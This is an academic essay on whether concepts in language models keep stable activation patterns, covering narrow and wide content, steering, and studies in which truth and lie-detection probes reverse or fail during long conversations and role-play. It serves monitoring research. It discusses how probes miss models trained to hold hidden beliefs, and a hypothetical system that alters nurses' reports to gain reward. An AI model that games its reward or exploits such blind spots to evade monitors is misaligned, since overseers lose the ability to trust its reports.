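Internalists can accept most of this and still insist that the two Oscars share something important. Both drink what they call "water" when they are thirsty, and a psychologist can explain this without knowing what the liquid is made of. Philosophers call the content the Oscars share *narrow content*, and content that depends on their surroundings *wide content*.

Putnam distinguished narrow psychological states from wide ones. Being jealous of someone is a wide state, for example, because the other person has to exist. He was sceptical about building psychology from narrow states alone, and thought that three centuries of failure counted heavily against it. Egan explains in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* that Burge also takes the thought experiments to undermine the view that psychology should classify people's states without regard to their surroundings.

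In 1987 Fodor proposed treating narrow content as a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a context and returns a wide content. For the Oscars' word "water", this gives

N(Earth) = H<sub>2</sub>O

N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The two men share N but live in different contexts. Similarly, the two assistants can share an intention to close account 7, but that intention is about Ana's account in one company and Ben's in the other.

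According to two-factor theories, which Ned Block and others defended in the 1980s, a state's meaning consists of its role in reasoning and action and its relation to the things it refers to. Søgaard takes a broadly similar view of language models. He argues that they have both inferential and referential meaning, and that different concepts get their reference in different ways. Internal relations may fix the reference of colour concepts, while names depend more on chains of communication that lead back to the person named.

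Narrow content is hard to put into words. If we say that both Oscars think water is wet, we use our own word "water", which is true only of H<sub>2</sub>O. Defining the narrow part by its role in reasoning also brings back the problem of deciding which inferences matter. But researchers don't always need a perfect description, because they can often say what a pattern would lead a network to do and check whether this stays the same.

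The network's whole internal state fixes its narrow content by definition, since exact duplicates share it. A single activation pattern is only part of that state, so it can be an anchor for narrow content only while it keeps the same role. Anchoring wide content requires further information:

| What we want to know | Example | What we need besides the activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The narrow part | The assistant intends to close the account with the label "7" | Evidence that the pattern still has the same role |
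| What it refers to | The account is Ana's | Which company's database the assistant is using |
| Which of two correlated things it represents | The pattern represents a collapsed lung, not a drain | What training rewarded, or what people use the network for |

How much the difference between water and XYZ matters depends on our purpose. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam observes that a translator of a remark about a glass of water on Twin Earth may or may not add a footnote about XYZ, depending on why they are translating it.

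### Reading a system's goals

Goals are difficult for theories that base meaning on information, because a goal is usually present when the thing it aims at is not. People want food when they have none, and a system could aim at something that has never happened. A probe trained to detect the presence of food would not find the desire for it. To identify a goal, we have to look at what the system does to bring something about, so the goal's functional role matters more than what it correlates with.

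The narrow part is often enough to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a developer runs one copy of a model in a simulated company and another in a real one, and neither copy can tell which it is in. If the first issues a command to delete all the customer records, the second will probably do the same in the same circumstances. The developer can predict this without deciding whether the first copy's goal was about real customers or simulated ones. To know what harm the command would do, the developer needs the wide part, because only one copy is connected to real records.

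Suppose developers train a system to keep patients healthy and reward it whenever nurses report that the patients are well. Health and good reports went together throughout training, so the system's history may not settle whether its goal is health or good reports. Researchers could test it in cases where it can get good reports without keeping patients healthy, for example by giving it a chance to alter the reports. If it alters them, we have reason to worry, whatever we decide about the content of its goal.

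The wide part is hard to avoid when people want to give a system a goal in words. Cappelen and Dever consider Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An AI system can follow exactly this law only if it shares our concepts of injury and harm. If it doesn't share them, they suggest checking whether its nearest concept depends on facts about human flourishing. A concept that covered broken bones but not grief might have a constant activation pattern, and a system that used it could cause a great deal of grief without breaking the law as stated in its own concepts.

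## Whether a concept keeps the same activation pattern when its context changes

Long before anyone could record a language model's activations, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether a neural network would use the same activation pattern for a concept every time. Paul Smolensky thought it would not, and used coffee as one example.

### Smolensky's coffee

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A concept such as coffee would then be a pattern over many of these features. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, describes how Smolensky looked for the coffee pattern by subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. The same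 procedure leaves burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder for a can of coffee, and brown beans hanging in mid-air for a coffee tree.

If we delete "cup with" from the written phrase "cup with coffee" and "can with" from "can with coffee", the same word remains both times. Smolensky concluded that a network like his, by contrast, has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one.

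This was part of a larger dispute over whether thinking requires symbols that people can recombine. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that it does, because anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Smolensky claimed that networks could explain this ability without such symbols, and Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that his solution did not work. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, summarises them as claiming that patterns spread over many units either cannot support systematic operations or can do so only by implementing a traditional symbol system.

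Smolensky argued that because the coffee pattern depends on context, his network does not implement the kind of symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Lormand grants that this argument is somewhat plausible at first. The meaning of a complex symbol such as "cup with coffee" is supposed to depend on the meaning of "coffee". But if the coffee pattern means one thing beside a cup and another beside a tree, its meaning seems to depend on the meaning of the whole.

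However, Lormand asks what makes all of these patterns represent coffee. Family resemblance is not enough, because Smolensky does not show that the patterns for the liquid and the beans are more alike, in any way that affects the network, than two patterns chosen at random. To represent both as coffee, the network would have to treat the liquid in the cup as the same kind of stuff as the beans on the tree. The state it used to do this could itself be a constant pattern for coffee.

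Lormand thinks Smolensky misdescribed the patterns. On his view, the pattern left after subtracting the cup represents a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, and it would represent that in any context. We could check by giving the network a cup of dry coffee beans. By Smolensky's own description, the pattern would not appear.

If Lormand is right, the activation patterns in the coffee example differ in content, so the example does not show one content with many realisers. If the network instead used unrelated patterns for coffee on different occasions, and these patterns did not stand for finer features such as heat or smell, the realiser would vary but we would have no reason to think the content did. Activations could change in either case, so an experiment needs separate evidence about whether the content stayed the same.

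Chalmers argues that it is useful for a concept's pattern to vary with context. If every word had a fixed pattern and the network simply added the patterns together, "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" would have the same representation. A network can distinguish them if the pattern for "John" depends on the word's place in the sentence, as it did in a network built by Jeffrey Elman. Chalmers therefore denies that a concept needs a context-free pattern that always represents it and never represents anything else. He also reports experiments in which networks worked directly on context-dependent patterns to carry out operations that depend on sentence structure.

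But the pattern for John could vary in this way and still have a constant part. It might be (5, 1) when he loves someone and (5, −1) when someone loves him.

### A constant part with context added, or no constant part

Here are two imaginary networks that represent coffee in three contexts:

| Context | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Can | (5, 4) | (−1, 4) |
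| Tree | (5, −2) | (−2, −6) |

In the first network, the activation vector is different in each of the three contexts, but its first number is always 5. If only coffee produces a 5 there, a probe that reads this number will detect coffee in all three.

The second network has no such constant. Multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 2 gives 5 + 2 = 7 for the cup and −1 + 8 = 7 for the can, but −2 − 12 = −14 for the tree. If we had looked only at the cup and the can, we could have mistaken 7 for a constant. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, we can usually find a direction along which hundreds of patterns have the same score, so a researcher who finds one has to test it in contexts that weren't used to find it.

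A detector can also work when no part of a concept's activation pattern stays the same across contexts. A detector for the concept of coffee works as long as coffee scores above some threshold and everything else scores below it, even if coffee's score varies a great deal above that threshold. The detector fails if a new context moves the concept to the wrong side of the threshold, as Andrew Lampinen and colleagues have reported for truth during conversations.

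### How context moves a thousand words

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured what context does to the vectors of about 1,000 English words. They used 23 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, with up to 32 billion weights. A neutral prompt asked the model to think of a concept and then named it. Five other prompts asked about the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word w in context τ is

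φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ<sub>0</sub>)

where r is the word's activation vector and τ<sub>0</sub> is the neutral prompt. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (3, 4) in the neutral prompt and (5, 3) in the sensory one, while "wolf" goes from (4, 2) to (5, 4). Their displacements are (2, −1) and (1, 2), which are at right angles to each other.

Hu and colleagues found that context did not shift every word's pattern by the same vector, so subtracting a single vector would not recover the original patterns. The leading component of these shifts, the direction in which they varied most, accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variance.

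Each prompt still seems to have pushed most words in broadly the same direction, with a large additional shift specific to each word. The usual method of finding the leading component subtracts the average displacement first, so a shift shared by all the words would not count towards the 7 to 15%. The paper also reports a mean squared angle of 0.43 to 0.75 square radians between a word's displacement and the average direction. This corresponds to a typical angle of roughly 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in such large spaces would be about 90 degrees apart.

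In the four models the researchers checked, the word-specific part followed some regularities. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, relative to the length of their original vector (the rank correlation was between −0.22 and −0.32). The more concrete a word was, the closer its displacement was to the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but they had the same sign in all four models and at all three depths tested. The second may be a problem for safety monitoring, because concepts such as deception are abstract, and the displacements of abstract words were less predictable from the average.

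Hu and colleagues then asked whether the displacements in one model could help to predict those in another. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted how each would move in a target model:

predicted φ(w) = Σ s<sub>j</sub> φ(w<sub>j</sub>) / Σ |s<sub>j</sub>|

The φ(w<sub>j</sub>) are the displacements of the remaining words in the target model. The weight s<sub>j</sub> is the similarity between the displacements of w and w<sub>j</sub> in the source model. If "fox" moves somewhat like "dog" in the source model (0.75) and a little like "wolf" (0.25), its predicted displacement in the target is

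0.75 × (2, −1) + 0.25 × (1, 2) = (1.75, −0.25)

Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B to three models from other families tracked how far the words moved and the part of their direction that differed from the average. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the predictions were little better than chance, so the word-specific movements are not just noise.

Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because the relations among their representations remain consistent. A structuralist would welcome this, but their evidence comes from using centred kernel alignment to compare one model with another under the same conditions. An anchor requires a single model to keep its relations from one context to the next. In the example, the distance between "dog" and "wolf" falls from 2.24 to 1 when the prompt changes. A rotated copy of the network would show the same fall, so the two networks would agree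 perfectly in each context even though neither kept its distances.

The content may also have changed. A prompt about sensory properties might make the vector for "dog" carry more information about fur and barking, and one about feelings might make it carry more about loyalty. That would resemble the coffee example on Lormand's reading. The displacements show that the whole activation vector is not a constant realiser, but without a separate check on content we can't tell how much of the change was in the realiser alone.

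### Detecting a concept and promoting it

A fixed activation pattern can detect a concept even though context changes words' activations considerably. The patterns that Nalagatla and colleagues found in isolated words still detected the same concepts in running text, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96.

"Dog" and "wolf" show how both results can be true. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), "dog" scores 5 in the neutral prompt and 5.4 in the sensory one, while "wolf" scores 4 and 6.2. If words for other things stay below 3, this direction detects animals in both contexts, even though every number in both vectors has changed.

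Nalagatla and colleagues also used a few words about weapons and violence to build a detector for harmful requests. They applied it at the end of whole prompts, some of which were harmless but used violent wording, such as a request to "kill a runaway process" on a computer. The detector separated these harmless prompts from harmful ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of eight models and 0.79 in the eighth. A pattern found in single words can therefore remain informative when the surrounding sentence changes what those words mean.

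Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, got a much less encouraging result when they tried to promote concepts instead of detecting them. Promoting a concept means making the model more likely to produce words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Using four models and 50 concepts, they calculated the direction in activation space that would best promote each concept in each of several contexts.

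A concept's best directions in different contexts were almost at right angles in early layers. Even in later layers, their cosine similarity was below 0.2 for most models, where 1 would mean the same direction. They should have been similar if the concept had one direction for this purpose. When the best direction from one context was tried in another, it generally kept only 10 to 40% of the alignment that the second context's own best direction achieved, and less than 10% in some early layers.

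Alignment is one of three factors in their analysis. For a small push v, the change in the probability of the concept's words is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in activations into a change in the scores of all possible next words, and r marks the words that express the concept. The symbols σ and Corr denote the standard deviation and correlation across those next words, weighted by each word's initial probability. The first factor measures how much the push affects the output. The second measures how readily the context allows the concept's words, since words that were almost impossible there are hard to promote. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others.

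When the first factor was low, steering had 84% less effect, and when the second was low, it had 95% less. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The factors can differ between positions in the same prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but 0.14 at the end. The estimated effect on the model's answer was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the end.

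A change in the best promoting direction doesn't show that the concept's realiser changes as much. Shafran and Geva calculated these directions in neutral contexts, where the concept was absent. They are directions that would introduce the concept, which may differ from what carries it when it is already there. The words that can express a concept also depend on the sentence. To bring up food after "I ate a", a model has to make words like "sandwich" more likely, but after "I went to the" it has to promote words like "supermarket".

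Even a constant pattern could produce the most extreme version of their result. Suppose a concept always raises the first two numbers of an activation vector by 5, but later layers respond only to the first number when the text is a question and only to the second when it is a list. The best direction for promoting the concept is then (1, 0) for questions and (0, 1) for lists, and neither has any effect in the other context. A probe along (0.71, 0.71) still detects the concept in both contexts, because the pattern is the same in both. Steering along the same direction would have 71% of the best possible effect in each.

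Something like this compromise seems to exist in real models. Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to directions that later layers were sensitive to on average. Compared with ordinary probes, these improved steering by a median of 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4%. A fixed direction can therefore be fairly good for both detecting and promoting a concept, although it may not be the best one for promoting it in a particular context.

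A state's functional role includes what it does in combination with other states. So when a pattern's effects change with context, a functionalist should count this as evidence of a changed role, and therefore of changed content, only if the rest of the context cannot explain the different effects.

### When the meaning of the word changes

Ambiguous words offer a more direct test because we know their content changes with context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared words such as "mouse" in sentences about a rodent and a computer. They measured the distance between the directions of the two activation vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In the largest of their three models (32 billion weights), the median distance rose from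 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. But the model's next-word predictions differed most in the late layers.

They also ran a control in one of the smaller models, using pairs of sentences in which a word kept the same sense, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for words with two unrelated senses. The whole vector changed even when the sense of the word did not, but it changed less. Part of the gap may reflect a change of subject, because the control sentences shared all their words and the ambiguous pairs usually did not.

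Scott and colleagues conclude that the network's late layers distinguish the two senses in a way that distance does not measure. To show that these layers matter, they took the word's vector from one sentence and inserted it into the other. When they did this late in the largest model, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched the sentence the vector came from. However, a vector near the end of the network does little except determine the next word, so moving it would transfer the prediction even if the word had only one sense. The swaps in the middle layers, where 66 to 69% of the words matched, are more informative.

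A bigger problem is that these models process text from left to right, so a word's activations cannot reflect anything that comes after it. One example swap pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the vectors there should be identical. In other pairs, earlier words settle the sense, as in "wireless mouse". Those pairs would give better evidence that a change of content changes the realiser, so it would help to see their results separately.

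Context can also change which aspect of a word matters without changing its sense. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models lists of four words with something in common, such as four birds or four sports. They measured how the last word's vector differed from its vector when the word appeared alone, then subtracted the average difference across all the lists. As a list grew, the remaining difference often settled on a direction specific to what the words had in common.

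Lepori and colleagues could predict much of this shift from the average of the words' original vectors, using the same linear map for every kind of list. The map also worked, though less well, on kinds of list it had not been fitted on. This supports the view that a word's vector has a constant part to which context is added. The vector for "robin" at the end of a list of birds still carries information about robins, along with information about what the list has in common. The information about the list is an additional content with its own realiser, so its presence doesn't show that the realiser for "robin" has changed.

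The same study contains better evidence of a changed realiser. Shuffling a list of birds changed the shift, although it did not change what the birds have in common. The average cosine similarity between the shifts before and after shuffling was at most about 0.6. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers measured the shift at the last word, which shuffling can change. Even so, models seem likely to carry the same information about a list in somewhat different ways depending on its order.

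Examples in a prompt can also give a word a new role. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated everyday words on a hidden grid and gave a model long sequences in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. Given enough of the sequence, the model learned which words could follow which, and its activation vectors for the words also came to form a grid. On the structural view, this change in the words' relations to one another changed their contents. A functionalist could agree that the contents had changed, since the model now used the words to predict moves on the grid.

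The old content can remain when a new context changes a concept's activation pattern. In one experiment, the prompt linked the days of the week in an unusual order. The ordinary weekly cycle remained visible in the two leading components of the activations, and the new order appeared in the next two. A monitor that read only the leading components would still identify Monday, but it would not detect what Monday meant in that prompt.

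## Whether a truth direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

A truth probe whose scores reversed during a conversation would be worse than one that only became less accurate, because it would label false statements as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

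### Measuring factuality

The researchers used yes/no questions, most of them written by a language model. They had the model rewrite each question to reverse the correct answer, so that "Yes" would not usually be right, and then checked the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and should have the same answer in any conversation. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

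The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation vector at the answer word. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the other 10% for testing.

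To summarise the results, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>) − φ(q<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)]

Here φ is an answer's score along the factuality direction, a<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is the factual answer to question q<sub>i</sub>, and a<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> is the non-factual one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If both scores fall by 4, it still adds 5, even though a probe with its threshold at 0 would now classify both answers as false. If the two scores swap, it adds −5. A negative margin therefore means that the direction ranks the answers in the wrong order, not that the scores have all shifted together.

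### Opposite day

The first test was a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. After the announcement, the truth direction separated factual from non-factual answers much less clearly, and after the examples the two groups had switched sides along it. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, though less cleanly.

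One explanation is that the direction had always tracked the answer the model is supposed to give, rather than factuality. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in ordinary use that answer is also the true one. On opposite day the game requires a false answer, and the direction may have followed it.

The researchers therefore fitted a new direction to generic questions asked both with no earlier conversation and after the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the answers by their actual truth in both cases. A direction that tracked the answer required in each context would get half of these examples wrong, so the regression needed a direction that still separated true from false answers after the prompt.

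They then tested this sturdier direction on two longer conversations that Gemma had not written, inserting each into Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part in it. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

The margin stayed roughly the same in both conversations for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first becomes readable, and persisted through the later layers.

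The model's own answers are a separate measurement. The margin compares where two given answers lie along a direction, while accuracy measures which answer the model favours:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
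| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In the two longer conversations, the answers and the margin for topic questions changed together, but they don't always do so. On opposite day, the model got only 11.8% of general facts right, yet a direction still separated the factual answers from the others.

The chakra result is stronger than the consciousness result. Scoring the consciousness questions requires deciding that a language model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. There is less room to dispute that an answer is false when it claims the model is a god.

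### What brings a reversal about

Gemma had not written the replies in the original consciousness conversation, but the results were similar when the researchers held the conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could.

Taking a position in the conversation seems to matter more. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, but it stayed below zero. The exchange also reduced the margin for generic questions, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them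 correctly.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This doesn't establish that size itself is the cause, since the smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the problem will go away in more capable models.

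The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a different direction to activations recorded just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "No" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push worked as it had at the start, so someone who had tested steering only in that conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long ones.

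Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. They add that the steering experiment doesn't show what the main factuality direction does, because they measured that direction only after the answer was in place. They also don't know what mechanism produces the reversals.

### Three readings of a reversal

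A reversal could mean that the direction still stands for truth and the model now represents different answers as true. Or the direction may always have stood for something else, such as what the current character believes. It may also have stood for truth at the start, but the network now represents truth in some other way.

The generic questions give the first reading some support. If the conversation had reversed the whole direction, the scores for facts about sound and vacuums would have reversed too. A truth direction should also respond to new information. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the claim that the children are wet. Probe scores for the claim depended on the premise. Moving the premise's activations along the direction also changed the claim's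 position on it, so the network seems to use such directions when it draws inferences. But irrelevant premises also changed the scores.

However, it seems unlikely that the model changes its verdict in every case. In the scripted argument, it would have to reverse its verdict on consciousness each time the other side finished speaking. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is a better explanation than a change in belief.

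Alternatively, Gemma's direction may never have meant truth, as has happened with other probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter model separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly, but gave reversed answers on sentences containing "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. The early probes had picked up something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

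Refitting the direction on opposite-day examples does not rule out a similar mistake in Gemma. Someone playing the opposite-day game knows the truth and says something else, so a direction for what the current character *believes* would pass that test. Such a direction would also fit the other results well. It would reverse in the chakra conversation, where the character sincerely believes in chakras, but not on the generic questions, since somebody who believes in chakras can also know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. It would swing back and forth during the argument and barely move after a story, because an author need not believe the story.

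But other experiments suggest that truth directions need not follow the character a model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They paired each role instruction with both the true answer and the character's false answer, so that a probe could not distinguish the answers by the instruction alone.

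They also trained their own probe on a mix of simple true and false statements and examples in which the instruction is always to give the wrong answer. In Gemma 3 27B, this probe distinguished true answers from the character's answers with an average AUC of 0.900, whereas a direction for the character's beliefs should have scored well below 0.5.

Another of their tests shows how much the training examples matter. The instruction describes a character called Nora who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. On such questions in Gemma 3, a lie-detection probe trained only on the true and false statements had an AUC of 0.000, so it always ranked Nora's belief above the truth. Adding the forced wrong answers to the training examples produced a probe that scored 0.999.

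In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They tested statements that are false today but that the figure would have accepted, such as statements about the luminiferous aether when the model played Darwin. The model played the roles convincingly, but its truth scores changed little. Still, for all 15 characters, role-play shifted the scores in favour of falsehoods the character would have accepted over falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. This effect was far smaller than in the chakra conversation. The researchers placed the statements in the user's turn, but report that moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference.

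These two studies set up a role in a prompt, whereas Gemma's largest reversals came after several turns in which the model itself appeared to argue for the view. That could be why the results differ. They may also differ because of the choice of questions, or because von Klinski and colleagues read activations at the end of the model's turn. An easy next step would be to run their probe on the chakra conversation, since both groups used Gemma 3 27B.

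There is also some evidence that context changes which direction represents truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, calculated a truth vector for each statement by subtracting the activations for a false completion from those for a true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage before the statement. In the four models they tested, the vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in the early layers and much more closely aligned in the middle ones, but they never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

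The experiment used single passages averaging between 51 and 658 words, so it didn't test long conversations. The model was also instructed to support or reject each statement, and the vectors may partly reflect that instruction. Still, if a short passage can rotate the truth vector, it would be risky to assume that a probe fitted before a conversation still points the right way at the end.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

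Lampinen and colleagues fitted their factuality directions only to generic questions, asked either with no earlier conversation or after the opposite-day prompt. Fitting another probe late in a conversation would help distinguish the three readings if the researchers chose its training questions carefully.

Suppose activation vectors have two numbers, and the old truth direction is the first. For simplicity, let a false answer always have the opposite vector to a true one, so that (3, 1) for a true answer means (−3, −1) for a false one. The vectors for true answers might then be:

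| What happened | Topic question, at the start | Topic question, late | Generic question, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict changed | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| The old direction never meant truth | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Truth moved to another direction | (3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The old probe gives the same scores in every row, first 3, then −3 for the topic question and 3 for the generic one. This pattern appeared in Gemma, and we cannot tell from it which row applies.

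Training a new probe only on late topic questions would not help either, because the probe could reverse the old direction and get every answer right in all three rows. The researchers need to train it on topic and generic questions together. If the model's verdict changed, no single direction will work, because a true answer to a topic question has the same vector as a false answer to a generic one. In the other two cases, the second number separates true answers from false ones on both kinds of question.

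The researchers can tell these two cases apart by applying the new probe to the start of the conversation. If it works there, the second number represented truth all along, and the old probe was tracking something else. If it scores everything at 0, the network began using the second number for truth only later.

Researchers would need to test the new probe on new questions about the topic, and preferably on other conversations that go the same way. To check that the network uses what the probe finds, they should also steer along both directions late in the conversation and look at effects beyond the answer to the question. After the chakra conversation, for example, they could ask what someone with chest pain should do. If pushing along the new direction changes whether the model recommends a doctor, while pushing along the old one only changes how it talks about chakras, that would be good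 evidence that the network now uses the new direction for truth.

A real change of verdict should also affect what the model says afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues tested for this by challenging models on false claims and asking further questions whose answers depended on those claims. Llama models trained on examples of a historical character's speech defended the character's false claims only 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. A Llama model trained this way defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and its truth scores for some falsehoods moved much further towards "true". If the chakra conversation changed Gemma's verdict, Gemma should behave more like this second kind of model.

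### Reading beliefs from activations

The reversals strengthen objections that philosophers had already made to truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on factual statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53 to 60%.

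Their deeper objection is that the training labels don't separate truth from other properties. To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth they can establish beyond dispute. Among such sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by some particular person. A probe could learn to detect any of these properties instead of truth and still pass every test. But people want to use probes on sentences whose truth they don't know, where truth may not coincide with the other properties. If Gemma's direction does follow the current character's beliefs, it is an example of this problem.

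Contrast-consistent search tries to find a truth direction without labels, by looking for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that other properties also meet this condition. For example, if the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed is 0.7, the probability that it is either false or not widely believed is 0.3. The method also did badly in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that scored at least 90% on generic questions with no earlier conversation. After the conversations, many of these did worse than chance even on generic questions.

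Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They treat the question as largely empirical, because keeping track of the truth might help a model to predict text. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern represents a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it, and it must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Gemma's factuality direction meets the first condition for generic questions, but nobody has shown that it meets the second. Whether the reversed scores are misrepresentations depends on which reading is right. If the direction represents the character's beliefs, the reversed scores on chakras are correct.

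Later tests of lie detectors gave similar results. Kretschmar and colleagues' benchmark, Liars' Bench, counts an AI system as lying when it states something it believes to be false. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the benchmark showed that some existing deception probes can fail to generalise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that when a prompt told models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the study checked against the models' written reasoning. A detector's success on models told to lie is therefore weak evidence that it will work on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

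Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness, because the weights z<sub>t</sub> that they give their features at position t depend only on the activation vector there. The same vector therefore gets the same features wherever it occurs in a conversation, so the method has no way to record that a pattern's meaning has changed. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out a further assumption. Training penalises the use of many features separately at each position and adds up the penalties. In statistical terms, this amounts to expecting the features at different positions to be independent:

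P(z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>T</sub>) = P(z<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(z<sub>T</sub>)

Lubana and colleagues found, however, that a model's activations on the preceding 500 pieces of text could account for up to 80% of the variance in its activations on the next piece. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew as the text went on, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that the number of features stays about the same.

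They propose splitting each vector into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new. For example, if the context predicts activity along (1, 0), the vector (4, 3) splits into (4, 0) and (0, 3). In their experiments, the predictable part followed slow changes, such as the events in a story, and the new part responded to the latest words. This could help reveal when a model has taken on a role in a conversation, but it would not show whether a reversed truth score in either part reflects a change of belief or only the role.

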